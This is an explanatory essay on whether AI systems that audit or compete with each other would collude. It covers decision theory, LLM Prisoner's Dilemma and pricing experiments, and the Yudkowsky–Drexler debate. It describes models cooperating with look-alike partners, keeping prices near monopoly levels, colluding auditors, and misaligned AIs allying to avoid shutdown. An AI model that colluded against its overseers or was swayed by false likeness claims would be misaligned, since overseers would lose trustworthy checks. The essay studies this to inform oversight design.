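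Hofstadter tried the game on twenty acquaintances, with the same payoffs in dollars. Each made a single choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector won $43 and each cooperator $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have won $57. People may be too different from one another for the argument to apply to them, or they may not believe it.

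Philosophers disagree about whether the systems should report or stay silent. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what its possible acts would cause. The payments system's choice has no effect on what the software system does, so the payments system should report and collect the extra 1 or 2, even if the software system is an exact copy. Under evidential decision theory, an agent compares how well it could expect to do, given that it had chosen each act. If the other system is a copy, an agent that reports can expect the copy to report too, which leaves it with 1. An agent that stays silent can expect 3, so it should stay silent.

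Defenders of the causal view point to cases in which an act would be good news but wouldn't cause the good result. Suppose a gene both causes heart attacks and makes people wake up late. Waking up late is then bad news about one's heart, but setting an alarm does nothing to protect it. On the causal view, staying silent to get good news about one's copy is the same mistake. Defenders of the evidential view can reply that pairs of evidential reasoners predictably get 3 each, while pairs of causal reasoners get 1 each. They can also say that two copies are more closely linked than a gene and an alarm clock, since the same procedure produces both decisions. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, builds on this link by having the agent choose as though it were deciding what the procedure does wherever it runs.

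The manager needs to know which decision theory the AI systems act on, not which one is right. Two copies will report each other if they reason causally but not if they reason evidentially.

### The similarity equilibrium

Few systems are exact copies in every respect, since even the same model can have different instructions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, therefore worked out what happens when agents are alike only to some degree. They use a number b, between 0 and 1, for the chance that if one agent changes its strategy, the other changes in the same way. Suppose both agents follow strategy s. They are in a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative strategy s′,

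u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b × s′ + (1 − b) × s).

Here u is an agent's expected payoff, with its own strategy listed first. The right-hand side is the agent's expected payoff from switching to s′ if the other agent also switches with probability b and otherwise keeps its current strategy. If b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing strategy alone. If b is 1, both agents switch together, so they settle on the common strategy that is best for both.

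With the payoffs in the table, two systems that stay silent get 3 each. If one switches to reporting, it gets 1 if the other follows and 5 if it doesn't. The likeness b is the probability that the other follows, so the expected payoff from switching is b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b. This is no more than 3 when b is at least 1/2, so mutual silence is stable in that range. Two systems that report each other get 1 each. If one switches to silence, it gets 3 if the other follows and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 3b. This is no more than 1 when b is at most 1/3, so mutual reporting is stable in that range.

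These thresholds apply when a system must either report or stay silent. The full definition also allows it to choose at random, and then mutual silence requires b to be at least 2/3, while mutual reporting requires b to be at most 1/4. If b is 0.6, for example, a system that switches from silence to certain reporting expects only 2.6, but one that switches to reporting 10% of the time expects about 3.01, slightly more than it gets from silence. Even if the other system also starts reporting 10% of the time, the two will rarely report at once, so they will rarely get only 1 each. When b is between 1/4 and 2/3, both systems randomise, and each stays silent with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 when b is 1/2.

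The expression 5 − 4b also appears in repeated games. Suppose two systems play the same game repeatedly, b is the chance of another round, and a single report ends their cooperation for good. Staying silent is then worthwhile if 5 − 4b is at most 3, so b must again be at least 1/2. Being half alike therefore supports silence between two systems that meet only once as much as an even chance of another round does between two systems with nothing in common. In this precise sense, Drexler's third and fifth conditions can replace each other.

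Likeness is less useful when a scheme needs many parties. If each other system follows independently with probability b, the chance that all the others follow in a group of n systems is b^(n − 1). When b is 0.9, a system can be 90% sure that one partner will follow but only 39% sure that nine partners all will.

A causal reasoner would reject all of this and would report its partner even if b were 1. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly as a description of how AI models behave. Causal reasoners can also cooperate because they are alike, if they can see how alike they are. In a model from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), two owners each give their agent a threshold, and an agent cooperates if its observed difference from the other agent is no greater than its threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and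 1. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. An owner who lowers one of them to 0.9 makes that agent defect 20% of the time, but also makes it visibly different, so the other agent defects 10% of the time. In this game, defecting adds 1 to an agent's own payoff and takes 3 from its partner's. The owner gains 0.2 from its own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, so it would do better to keep the threshold at 1. The change in one agent causes the other to defect, so no evidential reasoning is involved.

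This kind of cooperation did not arise easily in practice. When the researchers started with random agents and trained each to do its best against the other, the agents generally ended up defecting. After some initial training in cooperating with copies of themselves, they learned to cooperate, but only partly.

### How nine models responded to likeness

Kundu and colleagues also tested whether language models act on likeness. Nine models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the theory gives a threshold of 1/2 for both outcomes. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten decisions from each model at each step.

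When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models behaved much as the theory predicts: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

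GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%. It reasoned causally that defection has the higher payoff whatever the other player does, so both players will defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent. Its cooperation peaked at seven decisions out of ten at a score of 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores. In some of its answers at 80%, it calculated that cooperation had the higher expected payoff. At 100%, it argued that both players would defect because they reason identically and defection is the dominant choice. This is a sound prediction about two causal reasoners, and it shows that an agent can infer from likeness only that the choices will match, without knowing which choice both will make. GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every level and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

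A manager choosing auditors would prefer a model that reasons like GPT 5.4 mini, because it did not cooperate with its partner however alike they were. But the trend may be in the other direction. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

The models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. The researchers used another model to classify the reasons these models wrote down. Getting the most points for oneself was important in every setting, while concern for the players' total was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of a model's answers. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what decided its answer, but the choices also followed the incentives. When the researchers raised the benefit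 of a partner's cooperation, which lowered the theoretical threshold to 20% and then to 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. So likeness in cognition can be enough for cooperation between systems that each care only about their own points.

The effect was much weaker with more than two players. In a three-player game, each player could keep one point or put it into a pool that grew by half and was then shared equally. The theoretical threshold for cooperating is again a score of 50%, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates, starting at a score of about 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, Gemma cooperated only at a score of 100%, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. One reason may be that a 50% chance of agreement with each of two partners means only a 25% chance that both agree. The weaker effect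 is encouraging for an office with several auditors, although in theory the models could have gained by cooperating, and better reasoners might notice.

The models were also surprisingly uncritical of the scores. The researchers told them that the scores came from one of ten tests, which ranged from questions about decision theory to a questionnaire on everyday interests, such as whether one would like to drive a bus. The models behaved much the same whichever test was named. In two of the ten, the score compared sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent, so it carried no information about the agents themselves. Only DeepSeek and Gemma, of the five models in this part of the study, identified these scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated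 when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. People can be just as credulous, and help strangers more readily after learning that they share a birthday.

Each model was shown another model's answers and explanations on a test, but not its own answers, and estimated how similar the two models were. The estimates were high on every test, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions on which the models gave very different answers. Pairs of models then played the game with either these estimates or scores based on how often their answers to the exam agreed. The average payoff was 1.62 with the estimates and 1.02 with the agreement scores, where 1 means that both models always defect and 2 means that both always cooperate. Models that saw only the other's answers, without the explanations, gave lower estimates, so the models may be responding to a familiar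 style of reasoning.

A false similarity score could therefore have some of the effect of real likeness. A thief might persuade an auditor, without evidence, that the two of them think alike. A manager could use the same weakness to discourage collusion by telling the systems how much they differ. When the instructions described the other agent as 30% different instead of 70% similar, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. But Gemini hardly changed, and the next generation of models may not respond to such wording, so a manager would be unwise to rely on it.

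These were games for points, with no victim. A model that keeps quiet to win 2 points instead of 1 might still report a real theft, because it may have learned in training to be honest with the people it works for.

### When likeness gets in the way

Some schemes require the parties to do different things. For example, one system might have to distract a manager while another moves the money. If both create a distraction, the scheme fails because neither moves the money.

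*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in games of both kinds. Each model played one round against a copy of itself, without communicating, and was told that its partner was the same model. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, 0 meant the pair did as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and −1 meant the worst possible joint result.

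Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in two games where both players gain by acting alike. But in a game where players gain by choosing different actions, Gemma 3 12B and several other open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Two copies that reason in the same way tend to pick the same option, which lowers their score in this game. Choosing at random would have worked better, because the copies would have differed about half the time.

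The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly avoided this problem. Both beat the benchmark in nearly every kind of game, and Gemini reached the best joint result in five of the seven. Most of the advantage disappeared in games between teams of two or three agents, which the researchers ran only on the open-weight models. Most models scored below the benchmark in nearly every game when they had three actions to choose from.

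The study compared copies with a theoretical benchmark, not with pairs of unlike models, so it doesn't show how much of their success came from being alike. The failures are also less reassuring than they look, because the players in these games had no obvious way to decide who should do what, while the systems in an office have different job titles. Two copies could easily arrive separately at the rule that the payments system moves the money and the software system distracts the manager.

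Likeness can also help systems collude when neither is tempted to betray the other. If the manager offers no reward for reporting, two systems may both want to collude and hold back only because each fears being the only one to try. This resembles the stag hunt, in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. In the version Kundu and colleagues used, a shared stag is worth 5 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone is worth nothing. The models usually chose the stag even without a similarity score, but low scores deterred them. In this situation, a difference between the systems would discourage collusion only if they knew about it.

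### Whether unlike systems would collude anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think that differences between AI systems would not prevent collusion for long. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, and the children use treasure from a chest to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

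They also think misaligned AI systems would be most tempted to collude when the scheme seemed about to succeed. If humans used such systems to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, the systems would know that completing it would end their chances of getting what they wanted, so they would have a strong reason to look hard for a way to cooperate with each other.

Two systems with very different aims would still have that reason to collude. Suppose each values getting its own way at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If humans will otherwise shut both down, an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 to each, so both gain by joining forces and tossing a coin to decide which gets its way. Only directly opposed aims change this. If each values the other's victory at −1, the coin toss is worth 0, no better than being shut down. In an online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky granted that two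 systems with exactly opposite aims might betray each other, but thought developers had far less control over a system's aims than this would require.

The systems would still need a way to trust each other that didn't rely on thinking alike. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might inspect each other's minds to see whether a promise was sincere. If their minds were too hard to read, they might redesign themselves to be more legible, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that both trusted to represent them. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* treats inspection as plausible but argues that AI systems could form an alliance without it or any special decision theory.

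Drexler's reply is partly about the burden of proof. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of several AI systems avoid collusion, so a critic who rejects them all would have to show that every one leads to it. Drexler said that dismissing so promising an approach would take "something like a theorem". An example of copies that would collude does not refute Drexler's claim, because a designer can choose not to use copies.

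He also argues that an AI system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being an agent that pursues goals in the world, so he rejects the picture of twenty clever beings deciding whether to cooperate. A system might propose designs for a bridge, or look for faults in someone else's, and keep no memory from one question to the next. Different specialised systems would produce the plans, criticisms and budgets, and humans would choose between the plans. Such a system might never have occasion to collude, and any that considered it would have to account for the risk that a single honest critic, built differently, could expose the scheme.

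Yudkowsky accepted that one could probably get fairly weak systems not to cooperate, but he doubted that such systems could do anything useful enough to stop somebody else from building stronger ones a few months later. Drexler thought they could, by designing and helping to build strong defences before any dangerous system appeared.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether superhuman work has to come from agents with lasting aims of their own, and they could still disagree about this even if they agreed on every condition in Drexler's table. If it does, unlike systems have something to gain from an alliance, and their differences only make it harder to arrange. If specialised systems with no aims beyond the current task can do the work, they may have no common interest, and Drexler's obstacles need to stop only the occasional failure.

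Christiano's doubts about collusion rest on a similar point about what training rewards. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts a network to do better on the cases it meets and takes those cases as given. A system trained this way to stop cookie thefts will stop the theft in front of it, even if that makes the other agent less friendly tomorrow, because it has no reason to give up a reward today to influence what others do. Christiano expected more trouble from training that selects whole strategies for their long-run results, because agents that let each other steal do well in the long run.

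AI development since then has moved some way towards the kind of system that worried Christiano. Developers now train agents on long tasks and train groups of agents to divide up large software projects. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that this teaches the skills that collusion needs, because the same conduct counts as teamwork or as collusion depending on whether humans approve of the goal. It discusses a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board that nobody had meant them to have. Drexler's specialised systems remain possible, but a company that wants its agents to work well together has to remove several of his obstacles to collusion, starting with limited communication.

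The protection that differences give against collusion also depends on how hard it is for one AI system to inspect another. Copies don't need to inspect each other, because each already has a good idea of how the other will decide. A system that is stealing can't predict an auditor unlike itself in this way, so it risks being reported if it proposes collusion. That risk would shrink if AI systems learned to inspect each other reliably, although an honest auditor could use the same ability to catch the thief.

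## Pricing experiments with like and unlike AI models

Nobody has a long record of AI auditors covering up thefts for each other, so it is hard to test directly whether being alike helps them do it. Researchers have instead studied AI systems that set prices. Competing sellers act as a check on each other, though they don't intend to. This check protects customers, because a shop that charges too much loses them to the shop next door. If all the shops keep their prices high, the check has failed, and researchers can measure how badly by comparing prices or profits with what competition would produce. Sellers may keep prices high without communicating, by anticipating and responding to each other's moves, which economists call tacit collusion.

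### Measuring collusion

Most of the experiments use versions of one simulated market. Each seller offers a product that costs 1 to make, and all the sellers set their prices at the same time, round after round. A cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them, because the products differ slightly, and some customers buy nothing if every price is high. Seller i's share of the customers is

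q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − p_j)/0.25)),

where p_i is its price, the sum runs over all the sellers, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the products would charge. With four sellers these are 1.33 and 2.05, and each seller earns about 0.08 at the first and 0.20 at the second. The collusion index shows where the sellers' average profit falls between the two:

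Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If the sellers earn 0.14 each on average, the index is 0.06/0.12, or 0.5.

The sellers are in much the same position as the two thieves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If all four charge 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each of the others' profits falls to 0.08.

The index can be low even when buyers are badly off. If all four sellers charge 3.00, most customers buy nothing, each seller earns only 0.03, and the index is about −0.4. The few customers who still buy pay far more than a monopolist would charge. Judging how buyers fare therefore requires looking at prices as well as profits.

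### Why copies keep prices high

The later experiments build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two copies of GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds. The researchers told each copy to maximise its long-run profit, and said nothing about colluding or who or what its competitor was. They ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. The version that only repeated the importance of profit led to nearly monopoly profits, while the version that mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales led to lower prices.

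The agents kept written plans from one round to the next. Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in these plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by charging less for several rounds, so a price war was a real risk.

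No agent knew that it was facing a copy, so the similarity equilibrium, which depends on a belief about likeness, can't easily explain these prices. The threat of punishment can. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* sets out the conditions under which that threat works. Suppose two sellers charge a high price until one undercuts the other, after which both charge the competitive price for good. A seller earns D in the round in which it undercuts, C in each round of collusion and N in each round of competition. Its patience, δ, is how much it values profit in the next round relative to profit now. Collusion lasts if both sellers have

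δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this gives a threshold of 1/2, as in the repeated game between the two thieves. A seller that cares only about the current round has a patience of 0 and will always undercut. One such seller ends the collusion, however patient the other is.

Punishment also requires the other seller to notice. If it detects an undercut with probability ρ, the condition becomes

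δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

If the other seller always notices cheating, the threshold is still 1/2, but it rises to 2/3 if the other seller notices half the time and to 0.8 if it notices a quarter of the time. Collusion is therefore fragile when a seller can't see its rival's prices, because the rival can cheat with little risk of punishment.

### Unequal patience, data and size

The researchers tested these predictions with agents based on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The agents did not know how demand worked. They saw their own prices, sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds, and usually the other seller's prices too. The instructions gave each agent a patience of either 0.95 or 0. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds at most. Each row of the table averages ten runs. The competitive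 price with two sellers is 1.47.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent against a different type of algorithm, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent against a different type of algorithm, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
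| Large and small model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

The monopoly price with two sellers is about 1.92, so two patient agents raised prices nearly three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Unequal patience and unequal data both reduced prices, as the theory predicts.

It is less clear that the inequality itself reduced collusion. Two impatient agents are as alike as two patient ones, yet they did not collude at all. The mixed pair's prices were about halfway between those of the two equal pairs, as one would expect if each impatient agent simply lowered the price. The experiment with unequal data did not include a pair in which both agents lacked the data, and such a pair might have colluded even less. Collusion seems to depend on each seller being able and willing to punish the other, and two sellers can be alike without meeting that condition.

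In a typical run with unequal data, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices cautiously stayed at 1.60. The better-informed agent tried raising its price to 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55 to win customers from its rival. Its extra information would have helped it collude, but without a partner it used the information to compete.

The different type of algorithm was a Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error how profitable each price tends to be, given the two prices from the previous round. The researchers trained it against another Q-learning agent before pairing it with a language model. The language model at first held its price steady and wrote that it hoped to foster cooperation, but the Q-learning agent kept jumping between prices, and the language model then lowered its own. None of these pairs settled within 1,000 rounds, whether or not the Q-learning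 agent was still learning.

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one led to a final price nearly as high as two copies of the larger model reached. The larger model had about 32 billion parameters and the smaller about 14 billion. Both had been trained to imitate the reasoning of the same much bigger DeepSeek model, so they probably thought in similar ways and differed mainly in capability. Their prices took an average of 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for the two copies.

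The researchers attribute this to a division of roles. In a representative run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady, averaging 1.82 over the first 344 rounds, and often wrote about avoiding a price war. The smaller model experimented more and gradually learned to stay close to the larger one's price. Once the smaller model was reliably charging between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger model moved down to about 1.75, low enough to win extra customers without starting a price war. At final prices of 1.75 and 1.80, the larger model would have earned roughly 15% more than the smaller. This leader–follower pattern requires one seller to be predictable and the other to adapt, so the sellers don't need to be equals. The account rests largely on the models' written explanations of their pricing, which may not reflect what actually caused it.

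The researchers also repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, a patient and an impatient agent 36% more, and a pair with unequal data 42% more. The researchers read this as the same pattern. But the monopoly price is only about 31% above the competitive one, so all three pairs charged more than the price that would have maximized their joint profits. Assuming both sellers in each pair charged the pair's average price, the collusion index was about 0.14 for the two patient agents, 0.96 for the pair with unequal patience and 0.83 for the pair with unequal data. Buyers paid less when the agents differed, but on this assumption the sellers came much closer to monopoly profits.

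More sellers made collusion harder, even when all of them were patient copies of the same DeepSeek model. Compared with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, prices were 36% higher with three sellers, 11% higher with four and 3% higher with five, and the groups of five never settled. This comparison makes the larger groups look more competitive than they were. The competitive price for four sellers is 1.33, so the four copies' price of 1.63 was about 23% above it. Collusion had still weakened, since 1.63 is only about two fifths of the way from the competitive price to the four-seller monopoly price of 2.05.

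### Four companies' models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a broader test of mixed markets. It used the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. The researcher set them to reason as little as possible. Each market had four sellers, and there were eleven kinds of market. In four kinds, all the sellers ran the same model. In six, two sellers ran one model and two ran another. In the last, each seller ran a different model. The researcher ran each kind of market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and took the results from the last 50 rounds of each run.

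The third column of the table shows what the index would be if a mixed market were the average of the single-model markets. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average of the single-model markets | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
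| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

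Copies of the same model did not always collude. Four copies of Claude earned nearly monopoly profits, but half of the markets of DeepSeek copies ended close to the competitive price after repeated one-cent price cuts.

Copies did have the advantage of starting at the same price. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, so four copies began with a focal point, a price they could converge on without discussion. But in 4 of the 20 Gemini-only runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative arrangement that nobody had reason to leave.

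Mixing models had no general effect. The average index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were in the mixture seemed to matter more. Gemini started with the highest price, and both Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds, so prices in markets with Gemini tended to settle at a high level. Claude started lower and followed DeepSeek's early price cuts before its own price settled. None of the results for the two-model markets is reliable on its own, because with several comparisons a few will look significant by chance.

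The market with all four models was less collusive than the average single-model market, and chance is a less likely explanation here. Half of its runs ended near the competitive price, and its average price of 1.41 was the lowest of any market. The reason may be its GPT seller rather than its variety of models. The three two-model markets with GPT had an average index of about 0.07, close to the four-model market's 0.02. Among the other three models, the average index was slightly higher in two-model markets (0.66) than in single-model markets (0.58). The study did not include a market with only Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which would help to separate the two explanations.

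Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. The GPT agents' plans contained only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices and adjust if the gap grew too large, with no profit calculations. The GPT agents kept making small price changes and the other models kept responding, so prices usually did not settle.

This prevented stable collusion, but it did not reliably protect buyers. In 14 of the 20 GPT-only runs, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, so buyers would have been better off facing a monopolist. An erratic auditor might similarly break up a conspiracy by reporting everybody at random, but the manager would learn little from its reports.

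### Who collects the profit

Sellers in mixed markets shared the gains unequally. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that usually settled. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, but Gemini and GPT were again third and last.

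When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's slightly lower price drew enough customers to give its sellers an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's. After round 30, Gemini cut its own price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares this with an old theory of price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price up and the others charge slightly less and take its customers.

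This differs from the collusion in the theory of patience, where any undercutting brings a price war. Gemini tolerated some undercutting by DeepSeek, and prices stayed high because DeepSeek undercut only slightly. In the experiment with large and small DeepSeek models, by contrast, the leader eventually undercut the follower and earned more. A leader–follower arrangement can therefore survive whether the leader or the follower earns more, so an investigator who looks only for the party that gained most may miss the one that made the collusion possible.

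### Which differences disrupt collusion

A study of two-firm markets also found that mixing models made little difference. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had firms choose how much of two goods to produce, rather than what to charge. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival could. The firms colluded by dividing the market, with each producing mostly one good. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

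When nothing restrained the firms, pairs of the same model scored 2.80 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 2.93 (GPT-5 Mini) and 3.20 (Grok-4 Fast) on average. The three mixed pairs scored 2.93, 3.13 and 3.60. With 15 runs for each pair, the gaps are too small to show that mixing models made collusion worse, but there is no sign that it reduced collusion. The difference in costs may partly explain this result. Copies of a model often fail at tasks that require them to do different things, but here the firms' costs determined which good each should specialise in.

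These results can be explained by how each difference affects the sellers' ability to respond to each other. Some differences remove something that collusion needs. An impatient seller has no reason to give up profit now for the sake of future cooperation, a seller without data can't tell when to punish, and a Q-learning agent doesn't respond to a language model's attempts to cooperate. Differences in size, opening price or production costs leave the sellers able to respond to each other, and may also settle who leads or how they divide the market.

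Research on simpler pricing algorithms supports both points. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) tested algorithms that use only their own profits to learn which price earns the most. With most of them, prices fell to the competitive level or close to it. One exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours whichever price might still turn out to be the most profitable. When every seller ran the same version of UCB, prices stayed high. Earlier work suggests that this is because the copies try the same prices at the same time, which would make it hard for any of them to learn what it could gain by undercutting alone. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, prices quickly became competitive when sellers used different algorithms.

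Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, found nearly the opposite when sellers used the same algorithm with different settings. They simulated a million combinations of settings for two Q-learning sellers, varying how fast each learned, how often it experimented and how much it valued the future. Among the combinations that were best for the two sellers jointly, every highly collusive one gave them different settings. But when each seller's designer chose the best settings against the other's, both chose the same ones, and prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion between such algorithms requires their designers to cooperate. The language models in the mixed markets needed no such cooperation, because Gemini's high opening price and Claude's tendency to stop adjusting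 were present from the start.

So a manager choosing auditors can't rely on buying them from different companies. Giving them short horizons looks more promising, because an auditor that judges one case and keeps no memory of it has less to gain from doing a favour that another system might return later. Drexler's condition that decisions be made once is based on the same idea.

Restricting data is harder to apply to auditors, because an auditor has to see what the other systems do to check them. In a market, seeing what a rival does lets a seller punish it for competing. The office manager could let each auditor see the payments but not whether the other auditor had reported them. This would make it harder for an auditor to punish the other for being honest.

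### From prices to other misconduct

The models in the mixed markets were small or cheap, and more capable ones may behave differently. They might be better at finding a collusive price with an unfamiliar rival and at working out when undercutting would raise profits. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, so collusion is not just a mistake that weak models make. But their main experiment used copies of the same model, and these studies did not cover every mixture of leading models. The ranking of particular models will also go out of date quickly, since companies replace them every few months.

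The markets were artificial too. The same few sellers met every round, with fixed costs and no newcomers, which makes it easier to learn what the others will do. The agents couldn't talk to each other, which probably made unlike models look safer than they would be in an office. Talking would let unlike models agree on a price, which copies don't need to do if they all happen to start at the same one.

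Prices are also only a stand-in for other misconduct. In most of these markets, every seller could see what the others charged, while a thief tries to hide the theft. A seller that undercuts its rivals earns more at once, but an auditor that reports a theft gains nothing unless someone rewards it, so auditors might be easier to corrupt than sellers in that respect. But the agents were instructed to make a profit, and nobody had told them that high prices were wrong. A model that charges 2.05 for something worth 1.33 might still refuse to ignore a theft.

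*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a small experiment closer to auditing, in which agents checked each other's work and could exchange short messages. Cahyono replaced one of two colluding agents with a new agent running a different model. While the reward for accepting work continued, collusion re-formed within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

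## Whether restraint needs shared values: the record of states

In the pricing experiments, researchers usually told every seller to pursue profit. AI systems that check each other might have different aims or disagree about what conduct is acceptable, and it isn't obvious whether that would make them better or worse at restraining each other. States have long experience both with rivals that had much the same form of government and manners and with rivals that wanted to destroy their whole way of life.

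### Aron on similar and dissimilar regimes

In *Peace and War* (1962), Raymond Aron began with how strength is distributed among states, as do other realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by power. But he thought that a state's conduct also depends on how it is governed and what its rulers believe. In *Raymond Aron, réaliste néoclassique* (2012), Battistella quotes him calling absurd the idea that a Russia with another government and ideology would have followed the same diplomacy between 1917 and 1967.

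Aron called a system of states homogeneous if its members have the same type of regime and the same idea of politics. In a heterogeneous system, the states are organized on different principles and profess contradictory values. Europe between the wars of religion and the French Revolution was homogeneous, and the Cold War system was heterogeneous. The first also had several great powers and the second only two. But according to Battistella, Aron attributed the stability of the nineteenth century to the similarity of its conservative monarchies, and the instability of the Cold War to the conflict of ideologies, rather than to the number of powers in either period.

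Aron expected homogeneous systems to be more moderate, mainly because their rulers all fear revolution. Two kings at war may each want a province from the other, but neither wants the other's subjects to overthrow their king, because the idea might spread. Each would therefore rather accept a modest defeat or a modest victory than risk a revolution. Long-established regimes also follow customs that their rivals know, so each side can predict what the other will do. And kings can fight without hating each other, which makes it easier for them to make peace afterwards.

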